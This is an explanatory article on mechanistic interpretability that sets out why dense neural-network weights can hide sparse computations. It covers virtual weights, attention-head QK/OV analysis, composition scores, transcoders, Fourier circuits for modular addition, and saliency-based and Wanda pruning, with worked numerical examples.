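# When Dense Weights Hide Sparse Computation in Neural Networks

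## What does it mean for dense weights to hide a sparse computation?

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's value counts toward the next unit's value. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but rarely leaves any at exactly zero, so nearly every unit in one layer can affect every unit in the next. A particular behaviour may still depend on very few of those connections. Finding them is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks.

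A unit with three nonzero weights can compute a function of only one input. Suppose it takes inputs a, b and c, each either +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of 4a + 2b + c. Since 2b + c is always between −3 and 3, it can never outweigh 4a, so the output always equals a.

This conclusion depends on two facts that are not in the weights. If b could range from −3 to 3, then a = 1, b = −3 and c = 1 would give a sum of −1, and b would matter. And if the unit passed on the sum itself instead of its sign, every input would affect the output. Whether a connection matters therefore depends on the weights, the inputs the unit actually receives, and which output we care about.

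The general observation goes back to at least 2018, when *Dense neural networks as sparse graphs and the lightning initialization* started from the premise that a fully connected network with unequal weights does not carry information along every path. Its method classifies weights by value as activating, inhibiting or inactive. The resulting sparse graph held enough information to rebuild a network very similar to the trained one.

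### The parts of a network

A unit's value on a particular input is its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. In a common design, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When the earlier unit is active, a positive weight therefore raises the later unit's sum and a negative weight lowers it.

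Sometimes it is better to look at combinations of units than at single units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the basic elements of a network. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which means a weighted combination of units, or sometimes just one unit. In the good cases, it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image. A circuit is the set of units or features, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour.

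Most language models use the transformer architecture, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its own output. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers contain ordinary units like those above and work on one token at a time.

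Because the stream is a plain sum, a much later layer can still use what an early layer adds, unless something in between removes it. Elhage and colleagues capture this direct effect with a virtual weight, the product of the later layer's input weights and the earlier layer's output weights. It is not one of the model's stored weights, but it acts as a connection between two layers that may be dozens of layers apart.

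Rotating the residual stream can also hide sparse weights inside dense ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no preferred set of axes, so one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and have a model that behaves identically. A typical rotation turns a matrix made mostly of zeros into one with almost none, so the rotated model could have dense weights even if the original had very few nonzero ones.

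### Four things that go by the name "sparse"

The usual terms for a network with almost all, or only a small fraction, of its weights different from zero are weight-dense and weight-sparse. In an ordinary dense network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron has connections to thousands of others. But "sparse" can refer to at least four properties, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

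- Few weights are nonzero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code, and in the sparsest of them only about 1 weight in 1,000 differs from zero.
- Few units are active on a given input. The same researchers held their models to about 1 nonzero activation in 4.
- Few connections matter on a given input, in the sense that changing or removing one would noticeably change the output.
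- Few connections matter over a whole task, which means over all the inputs that make it up.

The number of connections a behaviour uses depends on how much error is acceptable, and is undefined until that is specified. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss (prediction error) on a task, normally 0.15. A lower target gives a circuit with more connections.

The 4-2-1 unit shows that a computation can be sparse without sparse weights or sparse activations. Only one of its connections matters, whether we consider a single input or all eight, yet none of its weights or input values is ever zero.

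Sparse weights limit how many connections can matter, since a connection with zero weight has no effect, but they don't determine how many of the remaining connections do matter. Sometimes all of them do. Suppose a unit has a thousand possible inputs but only three nonzero weights, 3, 2 and 2. With inputs of ±1, its output is the majority of the three, since 2 + 2 exceeds 3, so each of the three connections decides the result on some inputs. In other cases, many nonzero connections go unused. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, built from two MLP neurons and two channels of an attention head. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 nonzero connections between these four components and the rest of the network.

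Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse activations either. If each unit had a single positive weight coming from an active unit, every unit would be active. Gao and colleagues imposed activation sparsity as a separate constraint, but they also found that sparser weights made the residual stream sparser without further intervention. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity therefore seem to occur together in training.

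A network with few active units can still depend on many connections, so activation sparsity is different from sparse computation, though it is the property most easily mistaken for it. An inactive ReLU unit outputs zero, but its incoming connections may matter because they keep it inactive. Suppose one active unit, with a value of 1, inhibits a hundred others through weights of −2, and each of the hundred would otherwise have a value of +1. All hundred then output zero. Removing any one of the inhibiting connections turns its target on, which changes whatever lies downstream. A hundred connections therefore matter on this input, even though only one of the 101 units is active.

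A network that uses few units on each input can also use a great many over a whole task. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many separate blocks, and different tokens go to different blocks. Most of the model is idle at any moment, but most of the blocks may be used over the course of a task. Gao and colleagues count these models as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

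The connections that matter on one input can likewise differ from those that matter over a task. In the majority unit, reversing one of the three input values does nothing when all three agree. When they split two to one, reversing either of the two that agree changes the output. So at most two connections matter on any input, but all three matter over the task. Whether a task that uses few connections also uses few on every input depends on how we count them. It does if a connection counts for the task whenever it matters on at least one input. But researchers more often average over the task, and an average can barely change even when a rare input depends on a large part of the network.

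Whether a computation is sparse "over a whole task" also depends on what counts as the task. A network can use few of its connections for each image category and still need far more of them for all the categories together. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found circuits for single image categories in a vision network. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can stand in for the original. The overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

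A network is hard to interpret when its weights are dense but its computation is sparse, either on one input or over a task. The important connections are in the list of weights, but nothing in the list distinguishes them from the rest.

### Two routes to a circuit

One way to find sparse computations is to read the weights. Olah and colleagues did this for curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one, and when both detect the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. To check their understanding of the circuit, the researchers used it to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade version largely mimicked the original. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

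This route is attractive because the weights are the same for every input, so a correct reading of them covers inputs that nobody has tried. For the 4-2-1 unit, one inequality settles all eight cases. A unit with 300 inputs has about 10^90 possible input patterns, far too many to test, but we can still check whether one weight exceeds the sum of the others with a line of arithmetic.

The individual weights of real dense models are usually hard to interpret. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that the same is not true of dense models. A single weight can also take part in many circuits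 and contribute something different to each.

The other route is to intervene by changing something inside the running network and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes a unit or connection, for instance by fixing it at zero or at its average value. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. For the 4-2-1 unit, the natural intervention is to reverse one input at a time, and 24 trials cover all three inputs on all eight patterns. Reversing a changes the output on all eight patterns, while reversing b or c never does. An input's flip influence is the share of patterns on which reversing it changes the output, which is 1 for a and 0 for b and c.

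Interventions measure actual effects, including those that pass through ReLUs and indirect paths, and they work whether or not anyone can interpret the weights. They can also test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a task and whether it is necessary. Gao and colleagues froze everything outside their circuits at its average value, and performance on the task held up, so the circuits were sufficient. When the researchers instead removed the circuits and left the rest of the model alone, performance collapsed, so the circuits were also necessary.

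Each result applies only to the inputs tested. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) define circuit localization as the search for a sparse part of a transformer's computation that is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. They note that most established methods start afresh for each combination of model and task. Even within one task, a circuit found on short Python strings may not explain how the model handles longer ones.

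### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists have long distinguished wiring from influence, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to artificial neural networks. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) describes three kinds of connectivity, following a 1994 paper by Karl Friston. The last column of the table applies them to the 4-2-1 unit, assuming that b happens to equal a throughout the data.

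| Kind | What it records | In an artificial network | Between b and the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Which units have a connection, and how strong it is | The weights | A weight of 2 |
| Functional | Statistical dependence between activities, with no claim about cause | Correlation between activations | Perfect correlation |
| Effective | The causal influence of one unit on another | The change in one unit after an intervention on the other | None |

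Reversing *b* while holding *a* fixed shows that *b* doesn't help to drive this unit, though anyone who looked only at the wiring and the recorded activity would conclude that it does.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, proposes much the same translation for transformers, using weights, activation correlations, and patching or a derivative-based approximation to it. Friston's own notion of effective connectivity is slightly different. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) ties it to an explicit model of causal influences, and researchers estimate the model's coupling strengths by fitting it to recordings. That makes sense for a human brain, where researchers can rarely set one region's activity at will. In an artificial network, they can set any activation to any value and run the computation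 again, so they can define effective connectivity by the effects of these interventions.

The two fields also differ in whether the wiring or the influence is typically denser. Sporns describes the brain's structural connectivity as a sparse graph and its effective connectivity as a full matrix, with some influence between almost any two elements. In a simulation of cultured neurons, *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) found that when the neurons had the shortest axons, the inferred effective network was denser than the wiring even at the strictest threshold. A dense artificial network has nearly all possible connections, but most of them may carry little influence.

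Researchers use these names inconsistently. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons in a worm one at a time and labelled the pairs that responded reliably "functionally connected". They explained that they meant effective connections, which include signals over indirect paths. Their preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), lists several older names for such causal measurements, including "functional connectivity", and calls it confusing that the same term also covers correlations. Machine learning papers use the terms in other ways. *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (2026) applies "functional" to connections that lie on a complete path from input to output, which is a property of the wiring. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) refers to a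 trained network's weights as "effective connectivity weights", though in Friston's scheme they are closer to structure. When a paper reports a "functional connection", it is worth checking whether the researchers perturbed the network or only recorded from it.

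## What can be learned from the weights alone?

We can learn little from a single stored weight, so reading weights usually starts with virtual weights. We can calculate these between any two parts of a network that are connected only by weighted sums.

Suppose an early unit, when its value is 1, adds 2 to the first coordinate of the residual stream and −1 to the second. A later unit reads those coordinates with weights 3 and 6, so the early unit changes the later unit's sum by 2 × 3 + (−1) × 6 = 0. This result is the virtual weight between the two units, and it is zero even though all four stored weights are nonzero. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the input, so virtual weights are exact only up to that scaling.

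### Two matrices for each attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices, called query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that the head's output depends on these matrices only through two products, one of which is OV. If x_j is the residual stream at token j, the head computes a value, V x_j, for every token. At token i it averages these values, with token j's value weighted by A_ij, and multiplies the average by O. It adds the result, which is the sum over j of A_ij · OV x_j, to token i's stream. V and O never act separately, so the product OV fully describes what the head moves.

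The shares come from comparing token i's query, Q x_i, with token j's key, K x_j. Their dot product is the score x_iᵀ QᵀK x_j, and the softmax function turns token i's scores into shares that add up to 1. So the product QᵀK, usually called the QK matrix, determines which tokens the head attends to.

Both matrices still refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing in particular. In a one-layer model we can extend them to the tokens at either end. The embedding matrix E turns a token into a stream vector, and the unembedding matrix U turns the final stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. The product U·OV·E is then a table of tokens against tokens. Here is an invented one for a vocabulary of three words:

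| Effect on the logit of | when the head attends to "cat" | to "dog" | to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each word raises its own logit most, so this head copies. "Cat" and "dog" also raise each other's logits a little, as related words often do.

A real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a table with 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it with eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a mixture of tokens that the table, used as a matrix, turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. The table above has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 2, and the 4 belongs to the mixture of "cat" and "dog". If the head instead promoted "dog" after "cat", "the" after "dog" and "cat" after "the", each with strength 3, the eigenvalues would be 3 and −1.5 ± 2.6i. Copying shows up as positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix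 has as many negative ones as positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLPs were copying heads, and inspecting the tables gave the same result.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

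### Channels between heads

Heads in different layers can work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, it predicts B after the next A. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records in B's stream that the preceding token was A. The induction head uses this information in its keys, so at the second A it attends to the token that followed the first A, which is B.

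To find such pairs from the weights, Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score. Let M₁ be the OV matrix of the earlier head and M₂ the QK or OV matrix of the later one (for queries, the QK matrix transposed). The score is

‖M₂M₁‖ / (‖M₂‖ ‖M₁‖),

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes. They also subtracted the score expected of random matrices. In a two-layer model, the scores singled out the previous-token head that feeds the induction heads. A software bug had distorted the published diagram. The corrected version kept that connection but added others, including a second head on which two of the induction heads rely.

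The score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on GPT-2 Small, where earlier experiments had established that certain pairs of heads interact. Those pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A rough calculation suggests why. GPT-2 Small has a 768-dimensional residual stream, and each head reads and writes at most 64 dimensions of it. If two unrelated heads use all 64 of their directions equally, chance overlap gives a score of about 0.036. If the later head instead perfectly reads one of the 64 directions that the earlier head writes, the score rises only to about 0.039, so a real one-dimensional channel is hard to distinguish from chance overlap among the other 63 directions.

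The remedy is to split the matrix before scoring it. Singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. In the example, the component that carries the channel would score 0.125 by itself, compared with about 0.036 for the others.

Merullo and colleagues found outliers of this kind in heads that help GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A mover head copies a name from earlier in the text, and inhibition heads steer it away from the repeated name, John. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the mover head. To check that these components mattered, they removed the top-scoring one from each inhibition head in turn and ran the model.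 The mover head's preference for attending to Mary over John generally fell by 7–14%, though the removal had little effect for one inhibition head.

A component's singular value alone did not determine how much it mattered. Keeping only the best-scoring component in each inhibition head lowered the preference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04.

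Starting from one inhibition component, they could pick out most of the known circuit without running the model, but they already knew where to start. When the scores led them to a head that nobody had studied, they had to run it on text to find out what it did. They also found no outlying component between a previous-token head and an induction head, although the original score had detected this kind of connection in the two-layer model. The method also can't score query or key composition in models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and Gemma, because these embeddings put a position-dependent step between Q and K.

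### Getting past the MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but their nonlinearity means that multiplying their weight matrices together doesn't give their overall effect. With a ReLU between the matrices, the effect of one part on another depends on which units are active for a given input. Researchers have tried changing the MLP to make its weights easier to analyse, and training a more readable substitute for it.

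In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) showed how to analyze a bilinear MLP layer from its weights alone. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, with no further nonlinearity. If the sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the unit outputs x₁² − x₂². Each output of the layer is therefore a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a symmetric matrix can hold the weights for all the pairs. If this matrix has orthonormal eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k, the output is the sum over k of λ_k (e_k · x)², where x is the input vector. This rewrites the layer exactly for any chosen output and requires no data.

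In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues were large. The corresponding eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them preserved almost all of the accuracy. In a harder test, the network had to recognise images that resembled either one particular "1" or its negative. The main eigenvector, computed from the weights, showed the rule, including the target image.

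The results for language are more tentative. In a small model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit, which they say they cherry-picked, that promotes positive words when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a feature that promotes negative ones. Across features in three models, two eigenvectors were usually enough to approximate a feature's activation, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. But the features came from sparse autoencoders, which learn from a model's activations on data, so the analysis didn't use the weights alone. The method also applies only to models built with bilinear layers, which perform nearly as well as standard ones but have to be chosen before training.

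A transcoder is a layer that substitutes for an ordinary MLP and is much wider. It is trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few features active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which writes to it. The direct virtual weight from an earlier feature to a later one is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder. Multiplying this weight by the earlier feature's activation on a particular input gives its direct contribution to the later feature.

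*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) used these weights to describe features automatically. Its method, WeightLens, looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, either directly or through earlier features. It then runs the model on each candidate token and discards any that don't activate the feature. This produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The descriptions were about as good as or better than those made from activations, except that features more often responded to things the description didn't cover. The method mostly failed on features that depend on context. Activation-based descriptions of the features it missed were also poor, so part of the problem may be the features themselves.

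In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the output of every later MLP. A virtual weight between two of these features is the sum over all the linear paths between them, including those through attention heads. They used these weights to explain how a model adds small numbers. In other cases, interference between features often made the weights harder to interpret than graphs drawn for a single prompt, and the paper relies mainly on such graphs. A transcoder may also work differently from the MLPs it replaces. When the largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer model replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of a set of fairly difficult prompts.

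### Language models as readers of weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks as text. Given only the middle layers of three small language models, with the embeddings removed, it identified the language each model was trained on in all six attempts and listed exactly the attention heads that copy.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks. Claude could run code on the weights but could not run the networks. Without being prompted towards a method, it formed QK and OV products and compared composition scores with random baselines, much as Elhage and colleagues had done by hand. Its list of candidate induction heads included the true one in all 15 runs, but often included extra heads too. It identified the training language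 as "English" all 15 times, including for models trained on Python code and on Japanese in Roman letters.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split with image classifiers. Claude recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of animal and vehicle photographs, and correctly identified two groups among its outputs. Ahmed then reordered the outputs. Claude found the groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. This was a single run without tools.

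In both studies, Claude was better at finding structure than at saying what it was about. This is partly Claude's limitation, since an image classifier's weights do determine which images activate each output, and Astra's success suggests that middle layers may carry traces of the training language. But the difficulty also fits the earlier work, where the matrices became readable once researchers could link their inputs or outputs to tokens, pixels or known features.

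### Finding behaviour that nobody tested

The main advantage of weights, even in small models, is that they also cover untested inputs. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head uses one matrix to determine where it attends and another to determine what it predicts. If it raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Such errors were common in the researchers' tables. A tester would have had little reason to try those phrases, but anyone who understands the two matrices can predict the errors.

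Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to find a flaw in a digit classifier that they had trained without regularisation. Its eigenvectors put weight on pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of examples, so ordinary test images would barely expose the flaw. The researchers used the eigenvectors to build a pattern confined to those pixels, without running the network. Adding this pattern to images pushed the classifier towards a wrong digit of their choice.

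Weights apply to every input, but analysing them does not necessarily reveal everything a model does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that extracting circuits from weights is powerful when researchers already know which behaviour they want to explain, but that this work has not produced an inventory of what a model contains.

### Small networks that resist explanation

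Working out what a network does from its weights can be hard even when the network is small, as AlgZoo, a collection released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

ARC requires an explanation to let us estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without averaging over sample runs. The researchers fully met this standard for a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers. They divided the inputs into regions where the network is linear, compared the coefficients in each, and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They also more or less understand a 32-parameter network, with the help of some approximate symmetries.

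ARC has not fully explained how a network with 432 parameters works from its weights. The network has 16 hidden units, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one is impractical. ARC instead looked for small groups of units with few strong connections to the rest, and worked out approximately what five units compute. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. One of the five subtracts the latest number from the largest of the earlier ones. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but that network has 22 hidden units, and most units in the trained network have no known counterpart in it.

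ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. A much less complete explanation could still be useful. Readers of ARC's post have since made progress, mostly by running the network. One described the activity of four units very accurately in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. Another found that almost any ablation badly damaged accuracy. If that is right, nearly all of the hidden units matter across the task, and there may be no small set of units that does the computation.

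## Why is the size of a weight a poor guide to its effect?

A weight's size determines how much the next unit's sum changes when the earlier unit's value changes by 1. The weight's effect on the network also depends on how much the earlier value changes, whether the later unit's output responds to changes in its sum, and what arrives along other paths.

### Scale, inputs, saturation and cancellation

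The scale of a weight is partly arbitrary. Suppose a ReLU unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so an input of 1 adds 6 to the next unit's sum. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing one by 10, they become 20 and 0.3, and the input still adds 6. This works for every input, and for units with many weights, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). We could therefore make almost any incoming weight the largest in the network without changing what the network computes. We can rescale an attention head's V and O matrices in the same way, which is one reason to examine their product OV instead.

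Training often removes some of this freedom. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and for this unit the penalty is lowest when the two weights are equal, at about 2.45 each. But weight decay doesn't make weights in different parts of a network comparable, because their inputs may differ.

If the unit that feeds a connection is always silent, even a huge weight has no effect. If that unit always outputs 2, a weight of 50 adds 100 to the next unit's sum on every input and carries no information. The connection may still be necessary, since removing the constant 100 could switch off the next unit. *Dense neural networks as sparse graphs and the lightning initialization* explains that when all the connections into a unit are negligible, its output hardly varies, so even a strong outgoing weight lies on a "dead path". When a unit's output does vary, the weight's effect depends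 on the range of that output. A weight of 0.1 on a unit that ranges from 0 to 100 can move the next unit's sum by 10, while a weight of 5 on a unit that ranges from 0 to 1 can move it by only 5.

Saturation means that past some point, further input doesn't change the output. Suppose a unit outputs its sum, but never less than 0 or more than 1. It has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 5 and 3, so the sum is 8 and the output is 1. Removing the weight of 5 lowers the sum to 3, but the output is still 1. In a similar unit whose sum is otherwise 0.5, a weight of only 0.2 on an input of 1 raises the output to 0.7. ReLU units saturate on one side, since they output 0 for every negative sum. Attention saturates too. If one of two tokens scores 10 points above the other, it receives 99.995% of the attention, so a higher score can add almost nothing.

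Large effects can also cancel. Virtual weights account for cancellation between the coordinates of the residual stream, but not for cancellation between separate paths. If an input adds 8 to a unit's sum directly and −8 through an attention head, both connections look important, but their joint effect is zero.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes a case close to this in a trained one-layer transformer. One feature responds to line breaks in repetitive computer code. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, which would suggest that it depends on how far into the text a token is. But position also affects the feature through attention, and that contribution fell by about 0.99 whenever the direct contribution rose by 1. Their sum is therefore roughly constant, and is at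 most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The virtual weight from the line-break token itself was one of many weak positive ones.

### The choice of basis

Sometimes a matrix's effect can't be judged by looking at its weights one at a time. A 4-by-4 matrix with 1/4 in every position makes each output the average of the inputs, so it turns both (8, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2). All 16 entries are nonzero and equal, so ranking them by size doesn't reveal that the matrix passes on only one number, the average.

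We can see this by choosing different axes. If the first axis points along (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other three are at right angles to it, the matrix has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the corner. The computation is the same as before, even though the original matrix had no zero entries.

The best-known example from a trained network is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and it learned to add the remaining pairs almost perfectly. Its embedding gives each number a vector with 128 coordinates.

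Each coordinate is a list of 113 values, one for each number, and a Fourier transform rewrites that list as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles between 0 and 113. In the trained embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial weight, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The sixth shows that, even after the transform, a large weight can have little effect.

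The network uses these waves to turn addition into rotation. Write w for 2πk/113. For inputs a and b, the embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the output weights then produce cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

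With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

The matrix from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits has 57,856 entries, but ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of under 0.55% of its norm. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these directions. When they kept only the components of the neurons' activations along them, the loss fell by half. When they removed only those components, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

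Later work found the same pattern in simpler networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with a modulus of 23. Each neuron's 23 input weights, one for each number, closely follow a cosine curve, so three values (frequency, height and phase) describe them all. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on this task need not produce weights with just one frequency.

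Size can become informative again once the weights are expressed in the right basis. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the frequencies in modular-addition networks by the total power of the first-layer weights at each frequency, which requires no data. It then keeps or removes the top-ranked frequencies, with randomly chosen ones as a control, and finds that the networks do depend on the top-ranked ones. But waves are an almost obvious basis for clock arithmetic, and for most tasks there is no such clue to the right basis.

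### Estimating the cost of removing a weight

If we keep the basis we have, we can at least replace size with an estimate of how much the loss would rise without a given weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed such an estimate as an alternative to the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". They start from a Taylor expansion. If we change each weight w_i by a small amount δ_i, the loss changes by approximately

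Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ H_ij δ_i δ_j,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of weights. Here g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to w_i. H_ii is its curvature, which is how quickly that slope changes as w_i moves, and H_ij for two different weights describes how they interact.

At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, so the first sum disappears. Removing w_i alone means setting δ_i to −w_i and every other δ to zero. The only term left is the weight's saliency:

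s_i = ½ H_ii w_i².

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a saliency of 0.05. The second weight is 20 times smaller, but removing it should increase the loss by two and a half times as much.

Saliency solves the scaling problem. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the square of each incoming weight grows by a factor of 100 and the curvature for that weight falls by the same factor, so its saliency doesn't change. A weight on a silent unit has zero curvature and therefore zero saliency, however large it is.

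The estimate depends on three assumptions, and the first is that training has reached a minimum. If the loss has a slope of 0.05 with respect to the weight of 2, removing that weight changes the loss by −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08, so the network improves. Large models often stop training before they reach a minimum. The loss of Turner and colleagues' small transformer was still falling when its training ended.

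Adding saliencies to predict the effect of removing several weights also assumes that the weights don't interact. Suppose two weights of 1 and −1 act on the same input, which is always 1, and the loss is half the square of their sum. Removing either weight raises the loss by 0.5, so adding the saliencies predicts that removing both will raise it by 1. In fact, removing both leaves the loss unchanged, because the weights cancel. If both weights are instead 1 and the loss is half the squared difference between their sum and 2, removing either again raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2.

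Finally, the expansion holds only for small changes, and deleting a weight may be a large one. Suppose the saturating unit has a single input of 1 and a weight of 8. Its output stays at 1 when the weight changes slightly, so the weight's curvature and saliency are zero. But deleting the weight changes the output from 1 to 0.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, addressed the second problem with Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the interaction terms and uses them to adjust the remaining weights after each removal. They tested it on a network trained to compute XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed the correct weights every time, while Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by size sometimes removed the wrong ones. They wrote that "small weights can be necessary for low error."

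### What happens when researchers prune language models

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to reduce the compute needed to run it. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it directly tests whether size indicates importance.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with a method called Wanda. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input (the square root of the sum of the squared values) over a sample of text. Accounting for the input is important in large language models because a few of their activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes 1, but magnitude pruning would remove the first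 weight before the second.

Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage, but it measures the damage to one layer's output instead of the damage to the loss. Removing a weight w that multiplies an input x changes the layer's output by wx on each token, and squaring these changes and adding them up gives the square of Wanda's score. This squared error is zero before pruning, so the original weights are guaranteed to minimize it. But the score doesn't account for interactions between weights or for how later layers transform the change.

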